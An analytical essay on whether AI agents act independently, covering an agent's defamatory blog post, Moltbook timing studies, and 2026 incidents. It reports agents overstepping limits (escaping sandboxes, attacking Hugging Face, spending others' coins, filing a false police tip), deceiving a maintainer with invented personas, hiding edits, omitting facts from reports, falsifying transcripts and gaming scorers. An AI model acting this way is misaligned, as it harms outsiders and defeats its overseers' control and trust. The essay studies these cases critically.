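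An instruction to push back when necessary makes a quarrel more likely, but it doesn't specify whom to quarrel with or suggest publishing an article about them.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read as if a model wrote them. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator said they didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

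*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of agents on the social network Moltbook, goes further and argues that the human creator determines what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, so that the agent works like a "programmable persona". It rightly warns that an operator can configure an agent to do harm, and that harmful posts therefore needn't reflect any choice by the agent. But it concedes that some operators give their agents a lot of latitude, and in those cases we can't tell from the file alone who made a particular choice.

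Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, measured how much an agent's SOUL.md file affects its behavior. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Five of these had the same model and the same instructions apart from SOUL.md. The agent with the default file averaged 92 words per post or comment, one told to speak rarely averaged 9, and one told to explain things averaged 261. An agent with a contrarian file used phrases of disagreement about three times as often per sentence as the default agent. Each file was tested on only one agent, so chance could explain some of the differences, but they are large. A combative file could plausibly have made MJ Rathbun combative without any further instruction.

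### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% probability that the operator ordered the attack, or expected and approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the file to be combative and the case where the agent gradually edited it to be that way. These percentages are one well-informed person's judgments and were not calculated.

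Much of his evidence concerns who wrote the article, and only some of it concerns who chose to write it.

| Evidence | Did a model or a person write the article? | Did the agent or the operator choose to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | A model | Almost no help |
| Long, researched posts in quick succession, with invented facts | A model | No help |
| Plain apostrophes in the agent's posts, curly ones in the operator's | Probably a model | No help |
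| The operator's denial | A model | The agent, if the operator is honest |
| The SOUL.md file | Little help | The agent's choice becomes more plausible, if the file is genuine |
| A later apology, and no further attacks | Little help | Weakly against an operator out to cause trouble |

Suppose somebody initially assigns a 40% probability to an agent acting alone, 40% to an agent under orders and 20% to a human impostor. They then learn about the 59 hours, which they think are ten times as likely with an agent as with an impostor, but equally likely whether or not the agent was under orders. The probability of an impostor drops to about 2%, and the other two rise to about 49% each. The 59 hours make a human author very unlikely, but they don't help show whether the agent was acting under orders.

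To tell the agent's choice from the operator's, an outsider would need the text the model received just before it wrote the article, the history of SOUL.md, and the operator's messages. Shambaugh has none of these. GitHub recorded what the account did there, but not what anyone told the agent. The anonymous operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports, rotated between several models. These came from different companies so that no one company had the full picture. The operator published a copy of SOUL.md and described their messages, but an outsider can't check either. The agent published a copy on its blog that matches except for lacking the last few lines, but the operator could also post there.

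The agent's statements don't help much. It wrote on GitHub that its operator didn't tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, which fits the operator's account. But it also claimed that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

One commenter on the blog suspected that the operator was role-playing through the agent, because the article's tone was so unlike that of the agent's other posts. A tester could investigate this by replaying the rejection. The file and the exchange on GitHub are public, so the tester could give both to an agent in a closed copy of the site and run it 100 times. Other runs would use the default file, or add a private order to retaliate. If 20 of the first 100 runs produced an attack, a secret order wouldn't be needed to explain the article. If 1,000 such runs produced none, the operator's denial would be harder to believe. But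 the tester would have to guess which model was in use and what was in the agent's memory, and the results would only show how likely such an agent is to attack, which can't establish what happened that week in February.

The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) describes the case as something the agent "allegedly" did, which is fair. A model almost certainly wrote the article and probably did so unprompted, but the claim that it was unprompted depends largely on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part.

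### Reading a schedule from the gaps between posts

In support of his 5%, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study that is the most ambitious attempt so far to detect human influence from the outside. He wrote that it estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots, but the study doesn't find that.

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Then the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and anyone with an agent's key could post in its name. Outsiders also couldn't tell what had prompted a post, because the agents' system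 prompts are hidden from them, as *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at timing instead. OpenClaw agents wake on a heartbeat, which Li puts at four hours or more for Moltbook. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post whenever they feel like it should make the intervals uneven. Li measures the unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

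coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Suppose Lina's agent posts on Moltbook at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The intervals average 4 hours with a standard deviation of about 0.63 hours, so their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 0.16. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.5, 9, 1, 20 and 2 hours, which average 6.5 hours with a standard deviation of about 7.4 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.14. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, so Lina's agent is classed as autonomous and the other as human-influenced.

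The calculation requires at least five posts per author, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had that many. Of those, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Shambaugh's 54% is presumably the 54.8%, but that is a share of classifiable authors, not of activity. It also doesn't mean that humans wrote the posts, since Li's theory is that people were prompting real agents.

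Li also traced six viral themes to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. Three (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) started with authors with irregular timing. Hostility to humans started with a mixed author, and the other two with authors who had posted too little to classify. No theme came from a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the episodes that made headlines were overwhelmingly human-driven.

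This evidence is weaker than it sounds because so few authors counted as autonomous. If we picked four classifiable authors at random, the chance that none of them would be autonomous is 0.847 to the fourth power, or about 51%, so Li's result would be unsurprising even if viral themes had nothing to do with human influence. Li also treats the sophistication of the first consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, as a sign of careful human composition, but language models write such posts easily.

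### A schedule is not a choice

Regular timing means that someone or something set a timer. Lina could write an advertisement for her bread and have a script post it every four hours, and the coefficient would be close to 0 even though she chose every word. An agent that nobody is directing can also have very irregular timing.

Li concludes that one person used a script to run four of the accounts in the dataset. The four accounts posted about a third of all comments in the first ten days, and almost all of their comments came on a single day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

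In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that regular posting is a useful sign of automation but denies that irregular posting proves a human author. An agent may act between heartbeats because somebody mentioned it, or because the site made it wait and try again. It may fall silent because its owner shut the laptop or ran out of credit. It may also wake, check the site and post nothing. If an agent with a perfect four-hour heartbeat has a one-in-five chance of posting each time it wakes, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is about 0.89, which puts it in Li's mixed group even though no human was involved.

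One of Lewis's examples is an agent called eudaemon_0, which made 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of its comments, each over 700 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, so no one was typing them. But eudaemon_0 mostly posted about how agents can trust each other, and its job was to build a security tool for agents. Its operator may therefore have supplied the subject without writing any of the posts or comments.

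Lewis also traces vocabulary. The agent AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household in Singapore, introduced the Arabic word *ikhlas* (sincerity) to the site, and eudaemon_0 was using it within hours. eudaemon_0 most likely picked it up from AI-Noon's comments rather than from its operator's instructions. Tracing a word is better evidence of the direction of influence than timing is, but it only shows where the word came from. AI-Noon's scaffold already contained Sufi teachings, so its household may have been the original source.

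*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication of Li's timing analysis, supports Lewis's criticism. It examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting after 40 days and found irregular timing in 99 of them, though the agents were plainly automated. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li's analysis is imperfect because the paper included comments, which Li deliberately left out, and counted a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular. Still, fully automated activity can clearly have irregular timing.

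They also quote Moltbook instructions for agents to check the site every 30 minutes, not every four hours. Both figures could be correct for different dates, since Moltbook changed its instructions six times while they were collecting data. But changing the heartbeat partway through would itself make an agent's gaps uneven.

The time of day when an agent acts is no more reliable as a sign of who chose the action. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity on the site peaked during American and European business hours, and infers that people often triggered the posts. Shambaugh saw a similar pattern when he plotted MJ Rathbun's activity, but he discounted it because much of that activity was a response to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

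### The shutdown test

Li relies mainly on what happened after Moltbook closed for about 44 hours because of the security breach. The site cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all authors. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular authors are the ones with people behind them.

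But every agent needed a person to bring it back after the reset. The first agents to return were the ones whose operators were paying attention, and an attentive operator may still let the agent write its own posts. Li also describes the effect of the reset in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that it delayed the autonomous agents, because their operators had to notice the outage, but in another that it disrupted human prompting, so whatever activity persisted must have come from the agents alone.

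The baseline of 36.9% also conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere. The paper combines two rounds of analysis. The first covered ten days and included authors with at least three posts, of whom 36.8% were irregular. The second covered fourteen days and included authors with at least five posts, of whom 54.8% were irregular. Li seems to have left the older figure in the text when updating the rest. With the newer baseline, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33, although the 87.7% may also come from the first round.

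The shutdown could have produced part of the result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. With nine ordinary gaps and one long one, the average is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12 hours and the coefficient of variation is 1.5. A perfectly regular agent would therefore count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Accounts that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart would be especially likely to have this long gap in their record.

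Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. According to Li's methods section, the site went down on 31 January and returned on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not 44. The introduction gives 1 February as the start, which would fit the 44 hours. But Lewis quotes a post from 2 February, and Li's own counts include comments from that day, when the site would have been down under either start date.

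The other signals don't independently support the timing method. In the first round, authors with irregular timing had somewhat more promotional and task-like content, but timing explained only about 3% of the variation. In the second round, timing and content had no significant association. Li still reports in the abstract that the signals converge, but in the discussion interprets their disagreement as evidence that they measure different things. That interpretation may be right, but it wouldn't validate the timing method.

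Li acknowledges having no posts whose true origin is known, and says in a closing note that the paper was written in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and may contain errors. Li's general suspicion of the viral posts is still reasonable, because the open database alone made the origin of any post uncertain. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) sensibly treats its results as patterns on the site rather than as evidence about independent agents.

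A proper test would use agents whose instructions the researchers know. Wilson and colleagues already had 13 such agents, all of which started on timers with standard prompts. A follow-up could run 100 agents on timers alone, have people prompt another 100 at times of their choosing, and ask somebody who doesn't know the groups to sort the agents by timing. It would also need a third group, in which people write the posts and a timer publishes them, because a timing method would probably class that group as autonomous.

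### The records that would settle a case

An outsider can do much better with four kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show about MJ Rathbun | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt behind the article | Whether the model had an order to attack Shambaugh | The scaffold may have shortened earlier messages into a summary |
| Every version of SOUL.md and the memory files, with the author of each change | Whether the agent or a person added "Don't stand down", and when | The operator controls the machine and could alter the history |
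| The operator's messages to the agent | Whether the operator saw or approved a draft | The operator could delete messages or leave out a channel |
| The model provider's own copy of the request and reply | Whether the operator's version of the prompt is genuine | The provider may not have kept it, and a model on the operator's own computer leaves no such copy |

The provider's copy of these records is the most valuable because the operator can't edit it. Switching between companies hides less than it seems to, because the scaffold has to send the relevant history with every request. The company whose model wrote the article would have received the personality file and any recent orders along with the news of the rejection. Investigators would need that request much more than a complete history from every company. A developer that runs its own agents holds all of these records itself.

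An outsider should check that an anonymous operator controls the agent before relying on anything the operator supplies. Shambaugh asked whoever came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts. This would show that the person had access to the account, but not that their story was true.

An outsider who has the records can answer this fairly easily. If the prompt contained the rejection, the personality file and nothing from the operator except "you respond, dont ask me", no person chose the article. If it contained an order to go after Shambaugh, the operator chose it, even if the agent wrote every word. The case would be harder if the prompt contained no such order but, an hour after the rejection, the operator had added a line to the personality file about not standing down. The file's history would show the timing, and most people would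 then suspect that the operator had this fight in mind.

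## Did the unauthorised actions disclosed in 2026 meet the standard?

Records of the kind Shambaugh lacked in the MJ Rathbun case exist for several incidents in 2026, because AI companies and a government institute ran the agents themselves. An incident meets the standard if the agent acted, no person chose or checked the step, and the step was more than trivial. Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures, so it helps that outsiders examined the best-known case.

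### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking puzzles. An agent solves a puzzle by breaking into a target program and retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI set the puzzles, started the runs and used weaker safeguards than in its public products, because it wanted to know what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

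Many of the agents got out of their test environments and found one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

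According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Early reports said that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their puzzles. They believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. The attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

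This mistake is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI chose the target. Anyone there who was directing the agents could have told them how the scorer worked, so would have had no reason to send them to Hugging Face to find out.

The agents' written reasoning also shows that they treated the attack as outside their task. One agent noted that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized". That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) claim on 29 July, a month before OpenAI published the reasoning, that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". Another agent wrote that its user had asked it to exploit the puzzle's target, not Hugging Face, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. In that exchange, one agent directed another, and no person directed either of them.

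Nobody reviewed these steps before they took effect. A team at OpenAI had noticed some message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents with the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

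OpenAI's own decisions did make cheating more likely. There were 198 puzzles, or 22% of the total, that none of its models had ever solved, and some of the puzzles were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. This helps explain why the agents were inclined to cheat, but not why they went to Hugging Face.

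The attack meets all three conditions, although the investigation had limits. METR's staff had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and checking OpenAI's own report was outside METR's remit. Some of the numbers may therefore be wrong, but none of these limits gives much reason to suspect that a person secretly picked the target.

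### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later in July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The models therefore differed a great deal:

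| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even for Mythos 5, 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's idea may therefore account for several of the nine.

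In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

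AISI had set the challenge and deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to deceive anyone, but it also had not told them to leave strangers alone, because it hadn't thought that instruction necessary. The clearest prohibition was in GitHub's terms of service, which GitHub confirmed some of the agents' actions broke. AISI had not set up real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

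In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended limits as the only way to solve the challenge. Those runs are weaker evidence, because the idea of breaking the rules came partly from the prompt. In other runs, agents went beyond the limits even though they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its Claude models, which broke into three organisations during tests. It found that they tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that deceives people only when it thinks they are characters in an exercise is less worrying than one that deceives them regardless, and the two would behave differently in future. But whatever the agents believed, no person chose the deception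 and the maintainer was real, so the attempt on the open-source project also meets the conditions. Its effect was small because the maintainer was careful.

### What switched-off safeguards explain

AISI ran its tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These filters block dangerous requests and outputs, and the public can't normally remove them. That may seem like a reason to dismiss the results.

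A missing filter can explain how an agent's action reached the internet, but not why the agent chose a target or invented a false identity. Suppose Lina's mail program asks her to confirm any email to a supplier, and she turns this feature off. That night, her agent cancels the flour contract by email. The email went out because she didn't have to confirm it, but that doesn't explain why the agent wrote it. The five other models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions under the same permissive conditions. This suggests that the conditions alone don't explain such actions, but with only 44 runs between the five models, the evidence isn't conclusive.

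Because the safeguards were switched off, we can infer little about how often the public versions of these models would complete such an action, since a filter might stop most attempts. A tester could separate the model's tendency from the filters' effect by repeating the challenge in a closed copy of the internet with the filters on, and counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If 9 runs in 43 still included an attempt but the filters blocked all of them, the model's tendency would be unchanged and the filters would be working.

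The safeguards OpenAI reduced may have included more than filters, and its main model was an internal research model it never meant to release. The Hugging Face attack is therefore even weaker evidence about the products people use. It is still evidence about what happens inside AI companies, which run their most capable models before anyone else does.

### The test cryptocurrency

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* relays OpenAI's account of an internal research model that, on 26 June, was working on a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, a task that didn't involve hacking. The model had to run code on Sepolia, a developers' practice network whose coins have no monetary value. The code needed a few of these coins, but the websites that give them away didn't supply any.

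The agent searched for other people's poorly protected accounts, found one with enough coins and spent some of them. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the coins were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. The account holder hadn't given permission, and nobody at OpenAI had approved the step. The agent's final report left out where the coins came from. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days later.

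The agent clearly acted independently of direction and supervision. When an obstacle appeared after the task had started, the agent found a way around it that nobody had suggested. But the effect was trivial, because somebody lost only a few coins that can't buy anything.

The agent might not have done the same with real money, since its stated reason for going ahead was that the coins were worthless. Researchers could test this by repeating the task on a closed network with an account that appears to hold $10,000 worth of coins. If the agent spent those as readily as the practice coins, the stated reason made no difference to its choice.

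### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was testing how well the model could use web pages. It had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about an unsolved murder. In the tip, the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

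According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in or register on a site, type in personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms in general. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which relays other outlets' reporting, reports that the model had been told to stop before the final submission. That instruction seems to come from a separate incident, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped. The difference matters because only the model in that incident disobeyed an explicit instruction.

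No person saw the tip before it went out, and no investigator saw it afterwards because the police website marked it as spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The model had more freedom than OpenAI's agents in one respect, because Anthropic left it to invent its own task. But its choice was close to trivial. Someone told that an agent had to make up a task and perform it on a page with a form would probably guess that it would fill in the form. A simple script that typed a sentence into every box and clicked "submit" would also have sent the police a worthless tip. The effect was trivial too, but only because of the spam filter. It would not have been trivial if a detective had spent a week looking for the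 imaginary witness.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). That doesn't fit the tip very well, since nothing was blocking the model. Anat Lior, a law professor, offers a better explanation in PhillyVoice, where she argues that the model treated anything not on a list of forbidden actions as acceptable.

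Persistence does fit another incident that Lior describes. A research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. The model was responding to an unplanned obstacle, whereas a form-filling script would have stopped at the error. UA.News adds, citing anonymous sources quoted by The New York Times, that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

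Anthropic has since stopped or redesigned some of these tests and reports that its new tools blocked all of the unwanted actions in a retest. This result is encouraging about the tools, but it doesn't show whether the models would still attempt those actions.

Lior also notes that, according to Anthropic, several of the incidents it disclosed happened during ordinary use of Haiku 4.5. Unusual test conditions therefore can't explain all of this behaviour.

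### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the nearest thing to a systematic collection of such incidents. METR began it for its report assessing rogue deployments. It contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use.

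METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within the bounds of its task. One further up gets past routine security or monitoring, and one in the top tier could resist an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, then places each incident within its tier. It bases the overreach score on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and the deception score on how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

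Grading with Claude lets METR apply one set of instructions to every incident, but 21 of the incidents come from Anthropic's own reports about Claude. If Claude were lenient towards models like itself, comparisons between companies would be wrong. The error would be limited, since Claude only moves incidents within a tier. METR could check for bias by having people score a sample without knowing which company's model was involved.

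Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. The July agents went somewhat further. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

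The 25 cases can't all be counted as nontrivial independent actions. The scales for overreach and deception cover whether the agent had permission and whether people could have found out what it did. They don't cover whether a person had suggested the step or whether it affected anyone outside the task. For example, an agent that secretly copied the answers to a programming test could score on both scales without affecting anyone except the tester.

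### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how the Loss of Control Observatory looks for incidents on the social network X. The researchers used search terms to collect posts with screenshots of, or links to, conversations with AI systems. Software scored each report out of nine, and after removing duplicates, the researchers counted those with at least five points as incidents. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted related behaviour, such as a single action against the user's intentions that the AI did not try to hide.

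They analysed more than 183,420 transcripts and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The observatory later recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which relays findings the observatory shared with The Guardian. Eastern Eye (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600.

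An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one. We can't get it by dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 transcripts, which gives about 0.4%, because the transcripts are only those that people chose to post and that matched the search terms. They leave out nearly all the occasions on which an AI did as it was told and nobody posted about it, and this omission would make the rate too high. They also leave out incidents that nobody noticed or reported, which is why the observatory thinks its count is too low. Most of this year's reports came from software developers, so the count is also weak evidence about agents in other kinds of work.

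The growth is harder to dismiss, because monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Increased interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but increased use might. If people gave agents twice as many tasks, incidents would double even if each task were as safe as before. Incidents jumped in July, when news of the Hugging Face attack may also have made people more likely to post.

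METR's catalogue has a similar problem. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it considered cheating, but included only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This mostly reflects which company publishes detailed accounts of its models' misbehaviour.

An incident rate may not help much even when we know how many runs were searched. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later and much larger search that found four, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, presumably because Claude had no opportunity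 to reach anything in most of the additional transcripts. Lina can't use either rate to estimate how likely her agent is to break into the mill's order system when it gets stuck.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To calculate an incident rate, the companies would also have to record how many runs gave an agent a similar opportunity, including those in which it stopped.

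### "Rogue", or just doing the task?

One reading of these incidents is that agents pursued tasks that people had given them, but by means that nobody intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that the word "rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. The Indian Express (2026) takes a similar view, comparing the Hugging Face attack to the behaviour of older AI systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted.

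This reading has a lot in its favour. It doesn't attribute malice or hidden goals to the agents, and it fits the finding that most of the trouble came from puzzles no model had solved. It also suggests practical remedies, such as checking that a task is possible and watching the agents attempt it.

On the other reading, choosing forbidden means against outsiders is itself independent action, whoever set the task. Hobbhahn argues for this in the same Scientific American article, pointing out that agents repeatedly used methods their operators hadn't authorised when those methods looked useful, even though the companies had strong financial reasons to prevent this. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, likewise stresses in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that nobody had specifically authorised the actions.

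Neither side denies that the agents acted, that breaking into a company is consequential, or that supervision was missing. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The two sides disagree about whether the agents acted independently of human direction, and in particular whether setting a task also counts as choosing the means.

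| Incident | What people chose | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The puzzles and the reduced safeguards | To work together and attack Hugging Face |
| UK institute, open-source project | The challenge, internet access and no filters | To target a real project and deceive its maintainer |
| Test cryptocurrency | A programming task | To spend somebody else's coins |
| Philadelphia tip | A random page and an instruction to invent a task | To write and submit a false tip |

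Mitchell's remark applies best to the first two incidents, where people had asked for some kind of hacking. Even there, it covers the type of action but not the target, as does Newport's argument about what the tested systems are for. If Lina asked a locksmith to practise on her back door and he opened the mill's instead, she would have asked him to pick a lock, but not the mill's. The remark doesn't apply to the other two incidents, because nobody had asked for stolen coins or false testimony.

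Responsibility is a separate question from independence. Willison writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which attributes the attacks to the institute without implying that it picked the targets. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist quoted by The Indian Express, accuses companies of describing a system in whichever way suits them, as autonomous when the harm is spectacular and as a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane.

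The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor want companies held responsible even for unintended harm. The Indian Express reports that the incidents led them to revise some of their views, because companies had implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. They still don't regard the incidents as evidence that people are losing control of AI, because the agents were pursuing assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there is little sign of persistent goals.

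They are right that the evidence falls well short of that larger claim. But the agents' work sometimes drifted far from the assignment. OpenAI found that some stopped considering what would help with their own puzzle and began collecting access and information for the group. One wrote that it had been given a hacking challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The group was still trying to beat the scoring program, so this isn't evidence that the group had a lasting goal of its own. By then, however, some agents were working on projects that other agents had given them, and the people who set the original puzzles didn't know those projects existed.

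## What is the smallest task that would settle the dispute?

The attack on Hugging Face met all three conditions, but people still argue about it, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count. Both sides would have less to argue about if they accepted a test's terms before it started. The task can be as small as selling fifteen tickets to an evening at a bakery, as long as the records show that the agent made the important choice.

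### Existence, reliability and luck

One well-documented success refutes the claim that no language model has ever taken a nontrivial step on its own, no matter how many other runs failed. A single success is very weak evidence that models can reliably take such steps, because reliability depends on how often they succeed. The gap between occasional and reliable success can be large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing enormous software engineering jobs, but estimates that the tasks they complete 90% of the time are much shorter.

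A sceptic could reply that a single success might be luck. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would produce a perfect email cancelling Lina's flour contract, but nobody would conclude that it can cancel contracts.

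Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model tries to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output, so trying doesn't require a will. A tester can check for this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails this check.

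Their account also explains why a failure shows less than it seems to. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may still get one wrong in bad light, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. To show that a model lacks an ability, a tester would have to see it fail under every suitable set of conditions. Nobody can try them all, so a failure is good evidence about the conditions tested and weaker evidence about others.

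A run in which the model doesn't try is not evidence about its ability, which is a reason to exclude refusals from a success rate, as Air and colleagues did. Harding and Sharadin want testers to decide in advance how to recognise an attempt. Otherwise, an enthusiast could dismiss every failure as a refusal.

### Why bets on AI often settle so little

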